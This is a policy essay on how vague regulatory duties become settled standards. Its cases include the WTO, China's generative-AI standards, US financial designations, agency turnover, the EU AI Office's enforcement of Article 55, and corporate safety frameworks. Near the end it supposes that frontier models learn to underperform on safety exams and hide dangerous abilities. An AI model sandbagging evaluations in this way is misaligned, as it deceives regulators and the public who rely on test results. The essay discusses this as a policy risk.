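A court's influence can evidently outlast the court. But the panels had more than two decades of decisions to draw on, while the AI Office has no judgments on Article 55. New questions at the WTO have also become harder to settle. In February 2026 the EU told other members that it found one panel's findings unpersuasive, did not expect other panels to rely on them, and would explain further once an appeal became possible (EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026)).

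As a replacement, 19 WTO members, counting the EU as one, agreed in April 2020 to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, who aim to decide within 90 days. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) lists seven members that joined later. In the first case under the arrangement, Colombia appealed on 6 October 2022 over its import duties on frozen fries from Europe, and the arbitrators' award reached the WTO 76 days later.

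The arbitrators mostly followed the Appellate Body but departed from it on one important point. Under the treaty on dumped goods, reviewers must accept a national authority's reading of the treaty if more than one reading is permissible. The Appellate Body had given this rule almost no effect, and the arbitrators revived it. Howse thinks they arguably did a better job than the original judges. If so, a substitute can improve the law as well as preserve it. The main weakness of this arbitration is that it binds only governments that agree to it. The United States hasn't joined, and the EU says Indonesia turned down repeated invitations.

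### China's answer

China made its vague rules on generative AI specific with very little help from judges. Its interim measures, in force since 15 August 2023, required providers of public services to take "effective measures" on matters such as accuracy and discrimination, and to respect "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion also had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

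The numbers came six months later. In February 2024 a national standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that tells providers how to assess themselves before they register. Among other things, a provider needs:

- a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000
- refusals of at least 95% of a sample of questions that the model should refuse
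- refusals of no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions
- a check of each source of training data, which it must reject if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

A revised version became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025 and took effect that November. Both documents are formally recommendations, but a company that needs to register has a strong reason to follow them. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year. Each registration gave officials another chance to apply the standard. The AI Office supervises too few providers to get as many chances.

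So a Chinese developer knew within months how many questions to ask its model and what score it needed. But officials still decide which answers are acceptable, and they don't publish reasons when they turn a company down. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation and had to ask other companies what to change. Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies, but few would want to sue one whose approval they need for their next product.

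The subject also partly explains the speed. A regulator that wants to stop political criticism knows roughly which answers it dislikes and can find them by asking questions. It is much harder to set a pass mark for whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. New open terms also keep appearing. In April 2026 China adopted interim measures on human-like AI services that prohibit "emotional manipulation" (Buza and Giardini (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*), so officials will have to decide how to distinguish manipulation from friendliness.

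### Arbitrators, experts and published decisions

Each of the likely substitutes for a court does part of its work.

| Substitute | Ends the dispute | Guides later cases | Checks the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | Yes, between those who agreed to it | Only if the award is public | Only if the regulator agrees |
| Expert panel | On technical facts, if both sides accept them | Yes, if it publishes its findings | On science, but not on the law |
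| Published, reasoned decision | Unless the company sues | Yes | No, but it gives judges something to review |

Arbitration works at the WTO because governments can agree to be bound by the result, which the AI Office probably couldn't do. In 2018 the Court of Justice rejected an arbitration clause in an investment treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia, because the arbitrators might have to interpret EU law and couldn't refer questions to the Court. The AI Office and the eighth developer might still ask an outside expert whether the biology test detects hidden knowledge, but they couldn't ask an arbitrator for a final ruling on whether Article 55 requires the test.

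The Act's Scientific Panel could help with that technical question. Its members know far more about testing than most judges do, and they could probably answer in weeks. But they advise the AI Office, so a developer that thinks the Office has exceeded its powers would gain little from their opinion.

A published decision is the most useful of the three because other platforms can check their own assessments for the failings it identifies. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million, confirming its earlier finding that the marketplace had relied on general information about the industry. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026), the Commission also fined Temu for underestimating how often users would come across illegal products and for failing to examine properly how its recommendations and influencer programme could make the problem worse.

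When the Commission writes such a decision, it is still judging its own case and may read the law too broadly. But the company can challenge a decision in court, which it can't do with guidance. If the AI Office wants an early ruling, it could start with a narrow legal question, such as whether an attack by a model counts as a serious incident. That would need far less evidence than a dispute over a company's whole testing programme, and the company could then ask the General Court to use its expedited procedure.

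## What fails when officials keep changing?

A published decision guides later cases only if the next officials choose to follow it. Suppose that for three years the regulator of the eight developers has accepted four weeks of testing and published its reasons. A new head takes over, calls those decisions a mistake and asks for eight weeks. The statute and the developers' tests haven't changed, but the officials no longer share a standard, in Hart's terms, and nobody can use the old decisions to predict the new ones.

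Small doubts about each successor add up. If every new head has an 80% chance of keeping the previous reading, that reading has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of surviving three changes. A developer planning a testing laboratory for ten years of use should then give the four-week reading little better than even odds of lasting that long.

If a third agency head returns to four weeks, that doesn't repair the damage, because developers have already learned that the answer depends on who runs the agency. Those that dislike the current answer have a reason to wait for the next head.

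### Four companies and an undefined threat

American financial law shows how this can go on for more than a decade. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a nonbank company, such as an insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision if its financial distress "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". Lawyers call such companies systemically important, so this threat is roughly the financial counterpart of "systemic risk" in the AI Act. Congress listed ten factors for the Council to consider but didn't define the threat.

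The Council published its first interpretation in April 2012. In 2013 it designated two insurers, AIG and Prudential, and a lender, GE Capital. It designated a third insurer, MetLife, in December 2014. Before that decision, Council staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from them. The members voted 9–1 to designate the company and explained the decision in about 300 pages.

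MetLife sued and won. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the Council had departed from two parts of its 2012 guidance while insisting that it had changed nothing. In that guidance, the Council had promised to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress and had explained how much economic damage a "threat" involved. Collyer also found that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She accepted that an agency may change its interpretation if it explains why, so her ruling didn't fix the meaning of the phrase.

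An appeal court might have clarified more, but the change of officials also prevented it from ruling. The judges who heard the Council's appeal in October 2016 seemed sympathetic to it, according to American Banker's *FSOC gives up effort to designate MetLife as SIFI*. Donald Trump won the presidential election the next month. The court put the case on hold in 2017, and in early 2018 it granted a joint request from MetLife and the Council to dismiss the appeal (Regulation Tomorrow's *MetLife SIFI lawsuit dismissed* (2018)).

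The Council released the other three companies under different circumstances. It released GE Capital in June 2016, under President Obama, after it had shrunk by more than half. It released AIG in September 2017, when AIG was about 10% smaller than at its designation. Prudential had grown by its release in October 2018. Its total assets had risen 17% since 2013, and its derivatives, one of the sources of trouble in 2008, had risen 37%.

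The Council's new members justified Prudential's release by arguing that their predecessors had overestimated how many customers would cash in their policies in a crisis. In his law review essay *The Last SIFI*, Kress calls the release illegal because the Council had promised to focus its reviews on material changes in the company or its markets. He also points out that the Council relied on a measure of expected losses in a market crash when it released AIG, but dismissed it a year later, when Prudential ranked third on it among American financial companies.

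According to Kress, Prudential apparently calculated that it could wait for friendlier officials. Its growth of 17% over five years doesn't prove this, since an insurer might grow by about 3% a year without any such plan. But Prudential did benefit from waiting. Before the release, an analyst told American Banker that the Council's votes would decide the outcome for Prudential, whatever happened in the MetLife litigation.

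Whether a company should restructure or wait for new officials to release it depends partly on how likely it thinks release is. Prudential estimated its extra compliance costs at $135 million a year, though it had a reason to estimate high. If a company with those costs thinks it has a probability q of being released each year, it should expect to pay $135 million divided by q before that happens, ignoring interest. At 5% a year, the total is $2.7 billion, so a company that could escape by restructuring for $1 billion should restructure. At 25%, the total is $540 million, so it should wait.

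### Three rewrites in seven years

The Council has also kept changing its interpretation. The latest proposal, FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), describes how the recent versions differ.

| Date | What counts as a "threat" | How the Council would proceed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Disruption that would cause "significant damage" to the economy | Examine individual companies in three stages |
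| December 2019 | Disruption that would cause "severe damage" | Start with risky activities across the industry; designate a company only if that fails and the benefits justify the costs |
| November 2023 | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | No priority for activities and no promise to weigh costs and benefits |
| March 2026 (proposed) | "Severe damage" again | Largely the 2019 approach, with more attention to economic growth |

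The first version lasted nearly eight years and the second nearly four. The Council proposed replacing the third after 28 months. Each change of party in the White House since 2017 has led to a rewrite. The 2023 version dropped the commitment to weigh costs, even though Collyer had said it was unreasonable to ignore costs.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council was still working on the final text in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The votes listed in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) for the 29 September meeting were on the Council's budget and minutes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) noted in April that none of the four companies was still designated.

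A Treasury official promised that the 2026 version of FSOC's guidance on nonbank designation would bring "much needed regulatory certainty" (American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*). The guidance would provide that certainty if companies believed that the next administration would keep it.

The Council published its interpretations, gave long reasons and let companies object, all of which should help settle what a standard means. Turnover among officials is the most obvious reason that didn't happen here. But the Council applied the phrase to only four companies, which may also have mattered. If there had been fifty designations, a new Council would have found it harder to call the whole practice a mistake.

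### What an agency loses in court

American agencies may change their policies, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Fox Television* (2009), which Collyer applied to MetLife, they must acknowledge the change. If people have relied heavily on the old policy, the agency must justify the new one in more detail than it would if there had been no earlier policy.

Until 2024, federal judges also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the agency had previously read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may still consider the agency's view, and the Court wrote that such views have traditionally earned the most respect when the agency adopted them around the time the statute was passed and kept them.

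An agency that keeps changing its reading of a statute gives up much of its influence over the judge. The Council issued its 2012 reading less than two years after the statute, but has since replaced it twice. A company could quote either later version against the 2012 one.

*Loper Bright* leaves room for agencies where Congress has deliberately given them discretion, for example with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly, but doesn't choose the answer. If a future federal AI law required "appropriate" safeguards and left the details to an agency, each administration could still change those details, provided it explained why.

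Agencies can also lose the power to penalise what companies did before the switch. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a new Labor Department view that drug companies owed their sales staff overtime pay. The companies had paid no overtime for decades, and the department had never brought a case. The judges thought it unfair to impose large liabilities after such a long silence. The hurried developer's competitors have three years of unchallenged filings, so they could make a similar argument if a new head demanded eight weeks and applied the rule to old releases.

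EU law gives companies somewhat weaker protection. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a pipe cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. But it also held that companies must expect the Commission to raise its general level of fines. A signatory of the Code could probably demand reasons if the AI Office ignored its own guidance, but couldn't insist that the guidance stay the same.

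### Washington's AI testers

Federal policy on AI safety has had even less time to settle. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers report on the training and safety testing of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished its permanent reporting rule. The threshold survived because California and New York later wrote it into their statutes.

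The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models, survived under a new name. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement kept largely the same responsibilities. The final version, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, dropped "safety" from the name and presented a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

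By March 2026, CAISI's focus areas included spreading American AI through the economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American models from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Its daily work changed less than this list suggests. According to the Financial Express article *Who is Arvind Raman?*, its scientists still examine unreleased models from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and study whether people could use them to develop chemical or biological weapons.

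CAISI's leadership has been less steady. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)). Fall resigned in July, after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for only three weeks, took over as acting director (Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026)). The department gave no date for a permanent appointment, and a September notice from the standards organisation ANSI, *Movers and Shakers* (2026), mentions only Raman's acting role.

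These changes make it harder for developers and officials to build a shared view of good testing, though they don't alter anyone's legal duties, because CAISI can't order a developer to do anything. A company handing over an unreleased model wants to know who will use the results and for what. Financial Express reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute involving the Pentagon. A developer might reasonably tell CAISI less after seeing that.

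### The AI Office's thirty-eight people

Europe faces a different risk. The AI Office has kept to similar themes since enforcement began, but it depends on very few people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in its evaluation unit in July. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official's figures of 38 people in the AI safety team and 145 in the whole office. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had asked for a safety unit of 100.

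The 38 extra posts reported in the press that summer were a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times estimate of about 40 people.

The AI Office is also a department of the Commission rather than an independent agency. Most of its staff are civil servants and other employees who stay on after an election, which gives it an advantage over an American agency that gets new leaders with each president. But it answers to a commissioner, and the current Commission's term ends in late 2029. On the earlier timetable, a first judgment on Article 55 would arrive in 2030, so a new Commission would have to decide whether to defend its predecessor's reading on appeal. That decision can determine whether the reading survives, as a similar decision did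 in the MetLife case.

American pressure adds to the doubt. Soares reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another digital law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". There is little sign so far that such threats have changed how the AI Office reads Article 55. It sent requests to American developers in August, October and November, and Commissioner Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the rules. But according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to tighten regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical drawbacks.

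In the waiting calculation, a developer has reason to wait if it believes that q, the yearly chance of a retreat, is fairly high, even without proof that pressure works. Early decisions could lower that estimate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. That period runs until early February 2027, and the proceedings planned against OpenAI and Anthropic would fall within it or just at its end.

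### When the people who know leave

A small team keeps much of its knowledge in its members' heads. The AI Office's private conversations with developers make this worse, because an official who spent months discussing one company's tests may be the only person who remembers why the office accepted them. If a quarter of the 38 safety staff left every year, about 16 of the original staff would remain after three years and about 12 after four. The office could hire replacements, but a newcomer who found "four weeks, accepted" in a file wouldn't know whether four weeks was enough for any model or only for the weak model in that case.

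Many of those who leave will probably join developers, which pay far more. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that it was hard to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in industry. He suggested bringing them in for "tours of duty" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). This would give CAISI current expertise, but its experts would leave regularly.

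Nobody seems to have measured how turnover affects an AI regulator. The best evidence comes from other public services. In a 2022 study, Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared Brazilian towns where the ruling party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. New ruling parties replaced more staff in municipal schools, and pupils' test scores there were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Schools differ from regulators, but the comparison is careful, and a team of 38 has fewer people to cover for a departure than a town's schools do.

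Movement between government and industry has benefits too. A former official can explain to a developer what the regulator worries about, and a former developer can tell officials which test results to distrust. But when officials leave for one company, that company learns how the agency thinks and its rivals don't.

### Making a reading last

The easiest remedy is for officials to write down their reasons. New staff can then learn why the office accepted a test, and successors who disagree have to argue with something specific. Collyer could detect the Council's change of position because the Council had written down its earlier one. Written reasons don't stop a determined successor, though. The Council explained at length both why it designated Prudential and why it later released the company.

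A public register of interpretations would help developers more. For each reading of Article 55, the AI Office could record the date, the facts, the reasons and any later change. For example, it might record that it accepted four weeks for a model that scored far below the level at which it could help with a biological attack. A developer with a more dangerous model would then know not to rely on that entry. If changes applied only to later models, companies would have less to fear from a reversal and less reason to distrust the current entry.

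New officials can rewrite registers, just as they can rewrite reasons. Publication does not prevent this, as the Council's guidance was public throughout. But a register of individual decisions is harder to discard than a general policy, because a successor would have to explain why each result was wrong.

Staggered terms slow changes in leadership. The Federal Trade Commission was designed with five commissioners on overlapping seven-year terms and no more than three from one party, which may help explain why its data security orders stayed similar for over a decade. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, by contrast, cannot make a designation without the vote of the Treasury Secretary, whom the president can replace at will. In April 2017 Trump told the Secretary not to vote for new designations during a policy review, except in an emergency, which blocked them, as Dechert's *And Then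 There Was One* (2017) explains.

Fixed terms protect against turnover only if members can finish them. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members before their terms ended. In Europe, moving the AI Office's powers out of the Commission to a board with fixed terms would require new legislation, and EU case law limits how much discretion an agency can have. This would take a lot of legal work, and the office's shortage of staff is a more pressing problem.

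A settled point lasts longest when legislators put it in a statute. Congress did this in 1994 with the core of the FTC's test for unfair practices, which the agency had already used under presidents of both parties, so a new chair can't drop it. California's SB 53 has a similar advantage over Biden's executive order, because the governor who succeeds Newsom in January 2027 can't revoke it alone.

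A statute can protect an institution without settling what its standards mean. A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a legal basis and $20 million a year, twice its recent budget, according to FedScoop. Its sponsor thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. The money might help CAISI keep staff, but the bill would protect continuity mainly by stopping a future administration from abolishing the centre without Congress.

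Legislators can also write a disputed view into law before anyone has tested it. The Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), a statement from the investment funds' trade group, welcomes the Council's proposal and urges the Senate to pass a bill on the same subject. The bill would protect a policy the group's members favor, which the next administration could otherwise undo, but it would also make any mistake in the current approach much harder to correct.

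The best candidates for legislation are therefore points that new officials have kept despite having reason to disagree. Article 55 has no such points yet, because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. It would still be sensible to legislate a timetable for reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold, since that would require each new Commission to look at the number but leave the decision to it.

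## Can practice settle on the wrong standard?

An interpretation of a duty can be bad even if it lasts through every change of officials. Suppose the eight developers and their regulator have settled on testing each new model with four weeks of written biology exams. If the newest models have learned to underperform on exams, the results will understate their abilities and the standard won't protect anyone.

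Agreement on a standard shows only what regulators and developers expect of one another. They may expect a particular safety test because it detects danger, or because it is cheap, familiar and fits the release schedule. Britain's 90-decibel figure for factory noise was well established, yet some workers lost part of their hearing under that standard.

In that case the standard stayed the same after the science advanced. Sociologists of law have described a more troubling process, in which companies interpret their duty in a way that suits them and courts then adopt that interpretation.

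### How paperwork can become law

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, called this process "legal endogeneity", because the content of the law comes from inside the organisations that the law should be regulating. Her main example was American employment law. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, sets out her stages, which run roughly as follows:

1. Congress bans discrimination at work in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but doesn't define it or tell employers how to avoid it.
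2. Lawyers and personnel managers advise employers on what the ban means, often with more attention to the risk of lawsuits than to equality.
3. Employers create visible structures, such as an anti-discrimination policy, a complaints procedure or a diversity office. Some of these work, but a company can also give the office no power or reject every complaint.
4. The structures spread until every well-run company seems to have them. Employees and their lawyers start to assume that a company with a procedure has obeyed the law.
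5. Judges see the same structures in case after case and accept them as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate. Employers then have a legal reason to keep them, whether or not they work.

Practice can settle on the wrong standard even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, a personnel manager can sincerely believe in a complaints procedure that employees are too frightened to use.

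### A thousand discrimination rulings

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last stage on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The researchers put about 51,000 opinions from a legal database in date order and took every fiftieth, moving to the next one if it didn't fit their criteria. Trained law students recorded how the judges treated 45 kinds of structure, from harassment policies to layoff plans. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to find out who won.

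A judge "deferred" to a structure by treating it as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. In a 1984 case, for example, an appeals court held it against a dismissed hospital worker that he hadn't used the grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him that using it would be useless. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a company's policy required an employee to report harassment first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing. The judge acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the company because "any reasonable policy will do".

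Courts deferred more often over time. Trial courts deferred in 20% to 30% of their opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. Appeals courts in the sample never deferred before 1980, but by the mid-1990s they did so in almost 30% of their opinions.

Employees were also less likely to win when judges deferred. Each structure that a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, after adjusting for the type of case, the court and the employee's background. An employee with an even chance would drop to about 25% with one such structure and 10% with two. If the judge had instead examined one structure and found it adequate, the chance would drop to about 23%, so an unexamined structure helped the employer almost as much as an examined one.

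These numbers can't show that deference caused the defeats. A judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the policy to support the decision. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole association, because it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, and it persisted in rulings where the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour. But employers with many procedures may have discriminated less or kept better records, and the researchers didn't measure whether the right side won. Nor could they study the many complaints that ended before any judge wrote an opinion.

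In 2011, Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little clout and the ruling depended on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's motive. This is especially relevant to AI because a model's hidden abilities are about as hard to observe as a motive, and the people it might harm have no part in the AI Office's talks with developers.

### Two views of privacy officers

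Waldman argues that the same thing is happening to data privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at companies that sell compliance products, watched product demonstrations and read the industry's own literature. He found that training sessions, audits and paper trails were replacing actual protection of people's data.

Vague law is only part of his explanation. Companies can also easily satisfy a clear rule that requires a document by producing one, and software can now generate much of the paperwork. This matters for the EU's Code because many of its most precise requirements concern frameworks, reports and logs. Making Article 55 more detailed wouldn't help much if the added details only concerned documentation.

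In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. These officers treated the legal rules as a minimum, and several described themselves as stewards of customers' data.

Mulligan and Bamberger told Solove that they later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and Britain, where they also interviewed engineers and regulators. They report in *The Modern Privacy Function* that, after almost a hundred interviews, they found privacy officers most powerful in Germany and the United States. According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, those two countries had more ambiguous regulation and the strongest privacy management. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more specific, tended towards compliance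 processes.

A vague duty can give a committed officer room to argue for more than the minimum. But because Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed recognised leaders, their answers are better evidence of what vague law makes possible than of what it usually produces. Five countries are also too few to separate the effect of vagueness from the other differences between countries such as Germany and Spain.

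Both accounts could be true of the same company. In earlier research, Waldman found that some engineers had a narrower idea of privacy than the privacy officers did. These engineers thought mainly about giving users choices and often put speed first. An AI developer could likewise have an excellent safety team whose advice never reaches the people who decide on the release date.

### Britain before the financial crisis

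Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks under 11 broad principles, with several thousand pages of more detailed rules beneath them. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) describes what happened when the FSA relied on banks to apply the principles sensibly.

The FSA checked that a bank had the right committees, systems and reporting lines, and left the business decisions to its managers. This approach reflected a belief among economists that markets corrected themselves and that companies were the best judges of their own risks. Politicians also wanted a "light touch", because London was competing with New York for business. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chair during the crisis, told Parliament that all the pressure had been to intrude less.

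Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, needed emergency support from the Bank of England in September 2007. Its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, had planned "close and continuous" supervision, but the staff responsible had monitored the bank only remotely and occasionally. The rest of the agency assumed that they were following the plan.

After the crisis, the FSA kept its principles but trusted managers much less. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began interviewing candidates for the most influential jobs in financial companies. By January 2010 it had held 332 interviews and rejected 25 applicants.

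Black points out that detailed rules failed in the crisis too, not just vague principles. Before the crisis, the FSA had strictly enforced one very vague principle, that companies selling financial products to the public had to "treat customers fairly". The FSA turned this into six outcomes, and companies had to collect evidence that they were achieving them, partly by sending mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. Some companies instead offered surveys showing that their customers were satisfied. The FSA replied that people could be satisfied with an unsuitable product because they couldn't judge it for themselves.

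Black attributes the difference partly to politics. Ordinary savers vote, and the companies that serve them can't easily move abroad, whereas governments were competing for the big banks' international business. She suggests the FSA's problem was arguably that it was "not principles based enough", since it never supervised the soundness of banks the way it supervised sales.

AI developers are more like the big banks. There are few of them, they can delay or withhold a model's release in Europe, and governments want their investment. An AI Office under that pressure could easily end up checking that a safety committee exists without asking whether it has ever stopped anything.

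### Who is in the room?

Independent researchers and the public are not members of the Signatory Taskforce. They can read a report after the companies have heard what the AI Office expects and had a chance to respond. Black noticed a similar imbalance in finance, where consultants and advisers often joined the conversations that gave a principle its meaning, but consumers rarely did.

Large companies also have an advantage over small ones. If keeping up with meetings, consultations and guidance takes two full-time employees, a company with 4,000 staff will hardly notice, but one with 20 has to commit a tenth of its workforce. The resulting standard could be too lax, because the companies that take part prefer cheap tests. It could also be too strict in the wrong places, because a large company loses little when the regulator requires an expensive procedure that the company already follows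 and its smaller rivals can't afford.

Some developers have not signed the Code, including Meta as of the end of July 2026, as Soares reported. Meta can therefore argue later that it never agreed to the signatories' reading, which makes the standard harder to settle. But a company that must show compliance in its own way may also reveal that the signatories have agreed on a poor test, which is harder to notice when everybody uses it.

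Leaving the companies out would be worse, because their staff run the tests, know which ones stop working and can estimate what a new one would cost. Without that knowledge, an official might require a test that no longer works on current models. Regulators in the older fields also took much of their content from industry. At the EU's pollution office in Seville, environmental groups take part alongside the companies and see the same data.

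The AI Office could do something similar by inviting outside evaluators and public-interest groups to the parts of Taskforce meetings that don't involve trade secrets or dangerous information. The Future Society's memo goes further and proposes that the wider expert community establish the state of the art. Many of those experts have worked for developers or hope to, so the office would still need to ask about conflicts of interest.

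### Do safety frameworks change anything?

California has moved through Edelman's stages unusually fast. Developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 then described the practice as an industry norm and made it compulsory. American judges took decades to give employers' policies comparable weight. Developers can be penalized for ignoring their frameworks, so the documents have some force, but vague promises can leave them with almost none.

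*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies and provides the broadest evidence on what happens inside companies, though "responsible AI" includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. It finds that staff are more aware of the risks, the work has become more routine and professional, and more companies use toolkits and guidelines. But many staff still lack training and support from their managers, and the tools often don't fit the products staff are working on.

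These studies mostly describe the work and rarely measure its effects. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia, so they provide little evidence about Chinese developers. The search for studies ended in August 2025, the month the EU's duties on providers began to apply, so the review can't include evidence of what those duties have changed.

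Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they see the industry up close and their employer has a stake in the rules. Still, Deng and colleagues want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, which a company seeking easy compliance would not ask for.

The most direct evidence about frontier developers comes from a few incidents. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a danger level in the company's framework. This was a burdensome step, and Anthropic gave the framework as its reason, though it might have added the safeguards anyway. By contrast, Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, and OpenAI adopted the narrower reading of its own ambiguous wording when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

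A more convincing study would follow several developers over time and record how long they tested, what they found and whether they changed the model or delayed its release. It would also record whether they moved a danger threshold just before a model reached it. The AI Office will soon have much of this information and could publish totals without naming companies.

### Do the first months matter most?

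SaferAI's policy lead expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, and the group sent its letter to the Commission before that period began. Touzet told Soares that the groups behind the letter wanted to call for early, active use of the Commission's powers before the first decisions, rather than criticise those decisions afterwards. In the letter, they argued that the whole system's credibility depends on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. Touzet would concentrate the office's small staff on the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and would not wait for a visible disaster before examining biological risks or loss of control.

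Practice could plausibly settle on the wrong standard. A developer that submits a thin report and hears nothing from the regulator will probably submit another like it, and its competitors will hire the same law firms, which may give them the same advice. If the regulator demands more after two years, that will look like a change in the law, and companies can complain that they relied on the old practice.

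Officials who prefer what the Commission calls "constructive dialogue" could reply that they can correct an early mistake. The FSA changed its supervision drastically without rewriting its principles. The discrimination rulings also suggest that the first months don't decide everything. In the first fifteen years, the appeals courts in the sample showed no deference, so a regime can start well and still drift towards paperwork.

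Regulators correct excessive strictness much more easily than leniency. If the AI Office demands too much, the company has the lawyers, the right and a strong reason to sue. Hardly anyone outside will know if the Office accepts too little, and those who do will rarely be able to go to court. The FSA corrected its leniency only after banks had failed. Starting too leniently is therefore the more dangerous mistake, and SaferAI is right to want early decisions.

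Deciding hastily which biology test is best would be a mistake, because a strict rule based on poor evidence could last for years. The AI Office would do better to start with clear failures, such as a report that leaves out required evaluations. It could set a review date for anything that depends on current science.

### Telling real compliance from paper

Judges in the discrimination cases did sometimes examine how employers applied their written policies. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its policy against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there, and had not mentioned it to her until she complained. The promotion would not have violated the policy as written.

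An official could examine a safety framework in the same way, by checking whether the developer applied it to a flagship model that was running late as well as to minor releases, whether the developer chose the danger threshold before seeing the score, and whether the wording supports the exception the developer claimed.

The official also needs to know whether the test can detect a dangerous model. Testers can check this by running it on models they have deliberately given a hidden dangerous ability. Suppose that one new model in five has such an ability, and that the test never flags a safe model. If the test catches only 30% of the dangerous models, a model that passes still has about a 15% chance of being dangerous, down from 20% before testing. If it catches 90%, the chance falls to about 2%. A developer using either version of the test could truthfully report that its model passed four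 weeks of testing.

Outside testers could check a developer's safeguards by mystery shopping. If a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, testers could make 500 such requests through the public product and should get about five dangerous answers. If they get 40, the reported rate does not describe the model people are using.

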